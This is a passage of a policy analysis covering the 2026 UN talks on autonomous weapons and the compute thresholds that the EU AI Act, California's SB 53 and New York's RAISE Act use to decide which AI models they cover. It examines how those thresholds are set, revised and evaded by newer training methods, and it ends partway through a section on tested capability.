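By November, negotiations had wide support. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had voted for a resolution calling for them. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference launch talks on a rulebook.

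The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead of binding rules, according to an NPR report in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. Russia delayed the conference on its first day, 16 November, by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. Israel also opposed binding rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported them.

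Accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. NPR listed both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, a Russian-language report based on the Guardian's coverage, put them in a group that preferred a political document. France said in a September statement that a mandate to negotiate was possible, but that it would work with others on one that everybody could accept, which may explain the conflicting accounts.

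The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one immediately.

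Nakamitsu has a point, because the group previously had only to formulate elements and must now produce an instrument. But the three states that opposed binding rules gave up very little. Any of them can still block a protocol in 2028, and even if they allow one, they do not have to join it.

Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. In den Bosch warned in March that this might happen. A separate treaty could use the expert group's definition and restore the ban on stockpiling without Russia's consent, but it would probably not bind the countries furthest ahead with the weapons. NPR notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. That example is less encouraging now that several European states have left the landmine treaty because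 they fear Russia.

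## How AI laws use compute thresholds and how the thresholds are changed

Talks on autonomous weapons need the consent of every participating government, but the European Union, California and New York could write AI rules without such agreement. All three used a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the two American laws start at 10^26. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold may still train and sell it, but has to assess risks, publish documents or report to a regulator.

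### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law on dangerous models would ideally measure how dangerous they are, but developers can estimate a model's compute before it exists, when nobody can test it. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an official copy of part of the AI Act's preamble, accepts that people may understand a model's full abilities only once it is on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the next paragraph, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources up front. For example, a company that has reserved 10,000 chips for three months can estimate how much compute its model will use before training starts.

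Compute also reduces a complicated question to one number. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decided in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not feasibly list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary too much. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one available at present.

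When legislators were drafting these laws, compute was a reasonable guide to capability because developers had been improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, both of which increase compute. Recital 111 describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability as of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and calls for the threshold to change along with the technology.

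### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, each usually a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these are multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

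Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the EU threshold.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are divided into sections and use only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use 49 billion at a time. It would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens, as would an undivided model with 49 billion parameters. The table uses the formula to show how much training text it takes for a model to reach each threshold in these laws. It also includes 10^23 FLOP, a lower figure that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

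| Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^23 | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1,700 trillion | 17,000 trillion |
| 49 billion | 0.34 trillion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| 70 billion | 0.24 trillion | 24 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 400 billion | 0.04 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 42 trillion |

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of it. The total is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At this rate, the company would pass the EU threshold after 29 days but would need more than nine months to reach the American one.

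The formula covers a single training run on a fixed set of text, but developers now do much more than that. Under Recital 111, the total includes fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks or behaviour, and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. This extra compute can push a model over the threshold if it is already close. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the first example. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text used 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to the original 6.3 × 10^24 gives 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold even though the size of the developer's model hasn't changed.

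### The EU's presumption

Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has some duties under the AI Act, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Companies whose models have "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers.

The 10^25 threshold affects which models carry these further duties, but the Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities or impact. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Recital 111, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has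 them. Compute is therefore a form of evidence, much as an implausibly large stock of a toxic chemical is evidence of a prohibited purpose.

Because the test is relative, an unchanged model could qualify one year and be far behind the leading models two years later. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that the models in this category may change as the technology advances and as society adapts to it. It calls 10^25 an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time.

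#### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The law firm Freshfields notes that a provider may have to give notice before training is complete, if it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. The company with 10,000 chips would know when it approved its 90-day plan that its model would cross the threshold, so it could not wait until the 29th day to notify the Commission.

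In the same notification, the provider can argue, with substantiation, that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category. A company whose model used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and now performs much worse than the leading models would seem to have a reasonable case. A company that only promises to be careful with a very capable model would not, because the exception depends on the model's characteristics.

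#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that never reached 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

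A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must wait six months after the designation and give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Annex XIII gives "biological sequences" as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A chatbot that also reads and writes DNA could qualify, but a specialised model that only produces genomes probably could not, however dangerous its designs. The drug-discovery program that proposed the unlisted molecule probably could not qualify either.

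#### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. This is hard to apply without a number, so under the Commission's guidelines a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

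The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the criterion. A model below 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is good at a wide range of tasks. Companies can use the threshold for a quick first assessment, but a model's capabilities determine whether it is general-purpose.

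These guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

#### Changes made by other companies

Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission assesses this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

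To exceed a third of the original compute for the 70-billion-parameter model above, a company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of specialist chemistry would use about one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. The presumption exempts thousands of small firms from duties they could not meet, but it also does not cover small modifications designed to make a model more dangerous, which the Commission would have to catch through its case-by-case assessment.

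#### Enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials can now request information, obtain access to a model to test it, require safety measures, make a company withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, and most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice.

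With or without a threshold, the Commission relies heavily on companies to report their own compute. It can designate a model as having systemic risk without being notified, but it first has to find out about the model. The OPCW relies on states' declarations in much the same way, but it cannot fine states as the Commission can fine companies.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold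 by training with integer arithmetic.

California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from what succeeds) or other material modification. A developer could therefore release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and make it a frontier model the next year by adding 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. EU law is less explicit about upgrades after release, since Recital 111 refers to compute used before deployment.

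SB 53 then sorts developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties, but only the large ones must publish a full framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

The revenue test protects small companies, but a company with little or no revenue may still be able to pay for 10^26 operations because it has raised billions from investors. Such a company would have the lighter duties even if its model were more capable than those of competitors with more revenue.

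#### New York's change of test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included tests based on spending. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version the governor first signed covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs to give the small model similar abilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

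New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's text early in 2026, before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version uses California's definition of covered models, so later training should count in the same way as in California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a revenue test identical to California's replaced the spending tests for developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

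Dropping the cost test was sensible. Suppose a developer rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rent halves, the same training costs $69 million, and the original law no longer covers the model, even though the model is no safer.

Removing the distillation clause is harder to defend. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the amended definition as referring only to a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A distilled model could have nearly the same abilities as its parent but be trained with a small fraction of that compute. The original clause was an unusual attempt to cover such models based on where their abilities came from.

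The two state laws still set different deadlines for developers to disclose safety incidents, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The amendments also cut New York's penalties to a tenth of their original level. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

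Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the New York law. A robotic laboratory that runs experiments with a rented model would therefore have no duties under the law, even if the model's developer did.

#### What the state laws add to the weapons conventions

Both state laws define catastrophic risk to include the risk that a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A large developer therefore has to consider this risk even if no one has made a weapon or intends to make one. Neither weapons convention places such a duty on a company. But the duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it doesn't cover a smaller model that gives the same help.

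### How each threshold can change

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods and chips improve. Better training methods let developers produce a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as chips get cheaper and faster, more companies can reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The AI Act mentions both developments without specifying which should take priority.

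| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the threshold | Delegated act by the Commission | New legislation | Probably new legislation |
| Covering a model below it | Designation by the Commission | New legislation | Probably new legislation |
| Excusing a model above it | Rebuttal, if the Commission accepts it | No procedure | No procedure |

#### Delegated acts

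A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of an EU law under a power granted by the legislators. Article 51 requires the Commission to use such acts to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission could therefore raise or lower the threshold, or reduce its importance by adding a test of what models can do.

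The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, contains the current procedure. The Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, of a change. The change takes effect if neither objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can take effect sooner if both confirm that they will not object. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the term is extended automatically each time unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Either body can revoke the power at any time.

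The procedure for delegated acts resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, but a single government cannot delay a delegated act. An objection needs a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of the Parliament's members.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps 10^25, and the Commission's website still showed that version in late November. Legislators reopened much of the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, delaying some duties and banning some uses, but they left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission also does not seem to have publicly designated any model below the threshold.

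The Commission has also changed a less formal threshold, the amount of compute that indicates a general-purpose model. According to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft of spring 2025 set this at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines, published that July, raised it to 10^23. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and other non-commercial researchers and did not represent the models that the Act should cover. The change took under three months from the start of the consultation because guidelines need no approval from Parliament or the Council. For the same reason, they do not bind a court.

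#### Reviews and new legislation

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, and recommend changes to the Legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The recommendations take effect only if lawmakers pass another bill. But the yearly report brings the question to lawmakers on a fixed date, whereas the AI Act provides for changes "when necessary", with no set schedule.

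*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In the meantime, no California official has the European Commission's power to designate such models.

New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the RAISE Act. The office could settle many details this way, but an agency normally cannot change a number set by statute, so changing the 10^26 threshold would probably require new legislation.

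Legislatures can change these laws quickly. New York replaced its developer test by the end of March 2026, months after the governor signed the original. This was an unusually easy case because lawmakers could copy a finished Californian text and the industry wanted the two laws to match. Lawmakers also did not change the compute threshold. A proposal to cover smaller models would affect many more companies, and some of them would oppose it.

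The EU's arrangement is the best of these in principle, because officials can raise or lower the threshold and can deal with a single unusual model without waiting for a general change. It also demands more judgment from officials. To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, they must decide that it is dangerous enough and defend that decision against a provider that has good reason to contest it. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the Commission has broad leeway to decide what counts as matching the most advanced models. A company planning a training run would prefer a number it can calculate.

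## Whether compute thresholds catch the newest AI capabilities

A compute threshold can miss a capable model that took little compute to train, or include an unremarkable one that took a lot. Both have happened. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The first models to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP have become ordinary because developers have since released much better ones. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) listed Inflection-2 and, by outside estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as above the threshold.

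Missing a capable model is a more serious error than including an ordinary one, which only adds some testing and paperwork for its developer. If a capable model falls below the compute threshold, its developer may have no duty to test it.

### Less pre-training and more reinforcement learning

Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more effective, mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods can cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

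Suppose a developer used to need 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training to reach a certain level of performance. With the newer methods, it needs 10^25 and 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is still just above the EU threshold but only about a ninth of the American one. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test used to measure performance.

GPT-5 broke the pattern in which each generation used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to keep up. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because it was short of time, with rivals ahead of it at coding. Epoch's analysis gives no total for GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It also counts only the final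 training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, partly because reinforcement learning could not keep using so little for long. By one estimate, developers are increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would reach 10 per cent after four months and 100 per cent after eight.

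In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because post-training usually added about 1 per cent, and no more than 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Their advice was reasonable then but would be a mistake now. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning would count as 6 × 10^25 FLOP under their method and 1.2 × 10^26 under California's, which includes both.

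### Compute spent on answering

After training, a model can also use extra compute to answer a question, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best. This is usually called *inference scaling*, and training thresholds don't cover it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The paper reproduces a chart in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

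The extra compute for a single question is tiny compared with training. The 70-billion-parameter model from the last section uses two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. Using 10,000 times as much compute brings the total to 1.4 × 10^18, which is less than a four-millionth of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model. Somebody with one difficult problem could afford this, although a company could not afford it for every customer.

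According to the same paper, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute, because performance levels off unless researchers find ways round the plateau. Performance seems to level off later in newer models trained to reason.

Lawmakers could try to add this compute to the total, but the result would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same weights might exceed the threshold in a laboratory but not on a phone. The paper suggests a second, lower training threshold as one possible fix, which the developer could at least calculate itself.

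### Copying a larger model's abilities

Distillation could also keep a capable model below a threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a large "teacher" model training a "student" that is nearly as capable but takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The firm notes that the EU could still classify the student by its capabilities, an option that California and New York lack.

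Counting the teacher's compute would not work well either. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^24. The student alone is at half the EU threshold. If the law adds the teacher's training compute, the student is above both thresholds, but so is every other model the teacher helps to train, including one that can only summarise emails. Epoch AI raises the same question about synthetic data but does not answer it.

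Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute rules. Someone who downloads a capable model and adapts it to a dangerous specialised task may therefore add almost nothing to the model's total training compute. If the original model was below the threshold, the new version probably will be too.

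### Changing the software around a model

In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one software setup and 99.9 per cent with another, with no retraining in between.

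The difference was mostly in what Astra could remember. In the Standard setup, it kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could build on earlier work. The table shows the scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
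| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second setup's best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run, so the higher score did not come from spending more.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official software. With OpenAI's setup, which kept the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

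Better memory probably helps with more than puzzle games, because many real tasks are long and involve learning from failed attempts. It might help much less with planning a chemical synthesis, which is very different from a puzzle game. ARC Prize also tried a third setup that let Astra write and run code. Astra built its own planners and search programs for each game, and small software libraries for the more complicated ones, without adding to its training compute.

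### The same result for less compute

If better training methods cut the compute that a given result requires by a factor of *g* each year, the time the requirement takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is

t = ln 10 / ln g

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would take 2.1 years to fall from the American threshold of 10^26 operations to the EU threshold of 10^25. At a factor of 6 each year, it would take 1.3 years. A further tenfold fall, to 10^24, would take the same time again. So a capability that first appears in a model at the American threshold could be available at the EU threshold within about two years, and below both soon after.

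Both rates are assumptions, and nobody has established the true rate with much confidence. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject, and researchers disagree about which performance test to use and when in training to apply it. A rate measured on text prediction may not hold for planning experiments. The rate also depends on what counts as a better method. Counting the tenfold reduction in compute from reinforcement learning would add the equivalent of more than two years of progress at 3x a year. At 2x a year, a tenfold reduction would take 3.3 years.

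Cheaper hardware further increases the number of companies that can afford the training. Using optimistic rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million and of 10^25 at $7 million. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with threefold annual efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of a $70 million result to about $3.5 million over that period. Regulators would have to watch many more companies, most of them below the threshold that once covered the same capability.

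### Open-weight and biological models

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 with downloadable weights, has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND, where N is active parameters and D is training tokens, puts its pre-training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. This excludes reinforcement learning. Kimi K2, another strong Chinese open-weight model from that year, used a similar amount. Both models were useful despite being below the threshold, though their successors may have crossed it.

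In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI judged that any frontier capability would probably be widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. A compute threshold might therefore give a government early warning of a new capability, but it would not confine that capability to companies the government supervises.

Specialised biological models are smaller still. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded this threshold by a factor of six. Its training compute, 6 × 10^23 operations, was still only about a seventeenth of the EU's general threshold. Several other models were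 within a factor of ten of the biological threshold.

Hooker saw no sign that these models were clearly riskier than earlier ones, so the lower threshold may simply have covered harmless research. Developers could also easily avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set, so that the much higher general threshold applied instead. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model, could work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

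Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological models. These models need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories. Data quality also seems to matter more for them, and researchers know less about how their abilities grow with compute. The compute figure is from 2024, and biologists have trained larger models since.

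### How many models are above the thresholds

According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. The table gives the paper's median forecasts for the total number of models released above each threshold by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
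|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1x a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when most of the compute went to the largest models.

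The real counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's ranges. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but that overstates it, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The method did better in 2024, estimating 23 models above 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model from real data.

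The forecast's database leaves out models that are not notable, so its medians are more likely to be too low than too high. On the other hand, the forecast predates GPT-5. Epoch AI later pointed out that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about 5x a year. Epoch AI separately projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

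These counts also don't measure how many models the law covers. They include models released only in China, and they could miss models that a company makes by heavily modifying someone else's.

The forecast for 2026 is hard to check because few outside estimates exist for that year's closed models. When developers do not disclose their compute, researchers have to infer it from other evidence. Epoch AI has searched for large models from lesser-known developers by looking for benchmark scores at least as good as the weakest scores of models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to find candidates. It is less useful for testing whether compute predicts capability, because it assumes a link between them, and a small, very efficient model could be mistaken for a large one.

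### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of the weaknesses above. They describe compute as a very crude proxy for risk because the two are linked by three imperfect relationships. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions on its training task, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. They want regulators to use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of a model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards its developer needs.

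Compute suits that limited purpose partly because it is known before training begins. The providers that rent out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs. With a given training method, a developer cannot cut compute to escape the rules without making its model worse. Other laws use similar filters. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, although a smaller platform might be more harmful.

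Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The thresholds also treat a model with careful safety training the same as one without any, and they penalise models that work in many languages, since each language takes extra compute. Cohere based its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. The company has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but that does not make the evidence wrong.

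Much of that evidence compares small models with larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

These comparisons weaken the case for the filter less than they seem to. They show that any fixed threshold will go out of date, but not that small models are the first to acquire dangerous abilities, because BLOOM was older than the small models that overtook it. Heim and Koessler also object that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a first filter.

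One defence of compute thresholds has weakened since 2024. It relied on the expectation that improvements after pre-training would remain modest and be unlikely to let a model skip generations of growth in compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly relied on the best language models having always been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 was an exception because it was among the best models without having used the most training compute. Llama 4 Behemoth was an exception in the other direction. Epoch AI names it as a model that used much more compute than GPT-4 without clearly beating the best rival models.

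The second-stage capability tests can clear a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to include some harmless models, which makes the EU's lower threshold easier to defend than the American one of 10^26 FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model of 2024 was GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the American threshold would have missed every model released that year.

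### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

#### A threshold that moves

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A simpler rule would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would give a regulator a steady workload. According to *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI already uses a relative definition of frontier models: those in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

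A model does not become safer when somebody trains a bigger one. If a moving threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, and that run grows from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26. A new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered, even if it gave a weapon maker the same help as a model covered before. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret. A risk index could correct for some of these problems, but officials would have to agree on what to measure and how to weight each part.

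#### The developer and its spending

A law could instead apply to companies that spend heavily on AI, whatever the size of each model. A rule based on the whole research budget would count experiments, which used more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than final training runs and serving customers combined, according to Epoch AI. It would have covered GPT-5 without anyone having to estimate the model's compute. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and software changes that never affect a training total.

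The leading AI companies spend enough to be easy to identify. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This rapid growth would make a spending threshold hard to set. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer, and might soon include companies that spend heavily to run ordinary services. Counting only research spending would help exclude those companies, but it would also give developers a reason to classify research costs as something else.

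The larger weakness of a spending rule is that it does not cover small developers, including those that build on someone else's model. A company could fine-tune a downloaded model for toxic chemistry on a few rented chips and stay far below the limit. The revenue tests in California and New York leave a related gap.

#### Tested capability

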